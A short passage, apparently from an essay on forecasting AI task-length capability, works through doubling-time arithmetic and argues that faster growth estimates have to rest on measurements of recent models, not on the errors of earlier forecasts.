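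The correction makes sense when a forecast still contains a known mistake. Someone who starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and uses the old doubling time of seven months will predict 32 hours ten months later. There is good reason to raise that prediction to 68 hours, because the old rate no longer fits and a doubling time of four months does give 68. Doubling it again to 136, on the assumption that forecasters always aim too low, amounts to claiming that the doubling time has fallen to 2.9 months. That may be true, since it lies within the range of METR's November estimate, but the evidence for it has to come from measurements of recent models, not from the errors in earlier forecasts.
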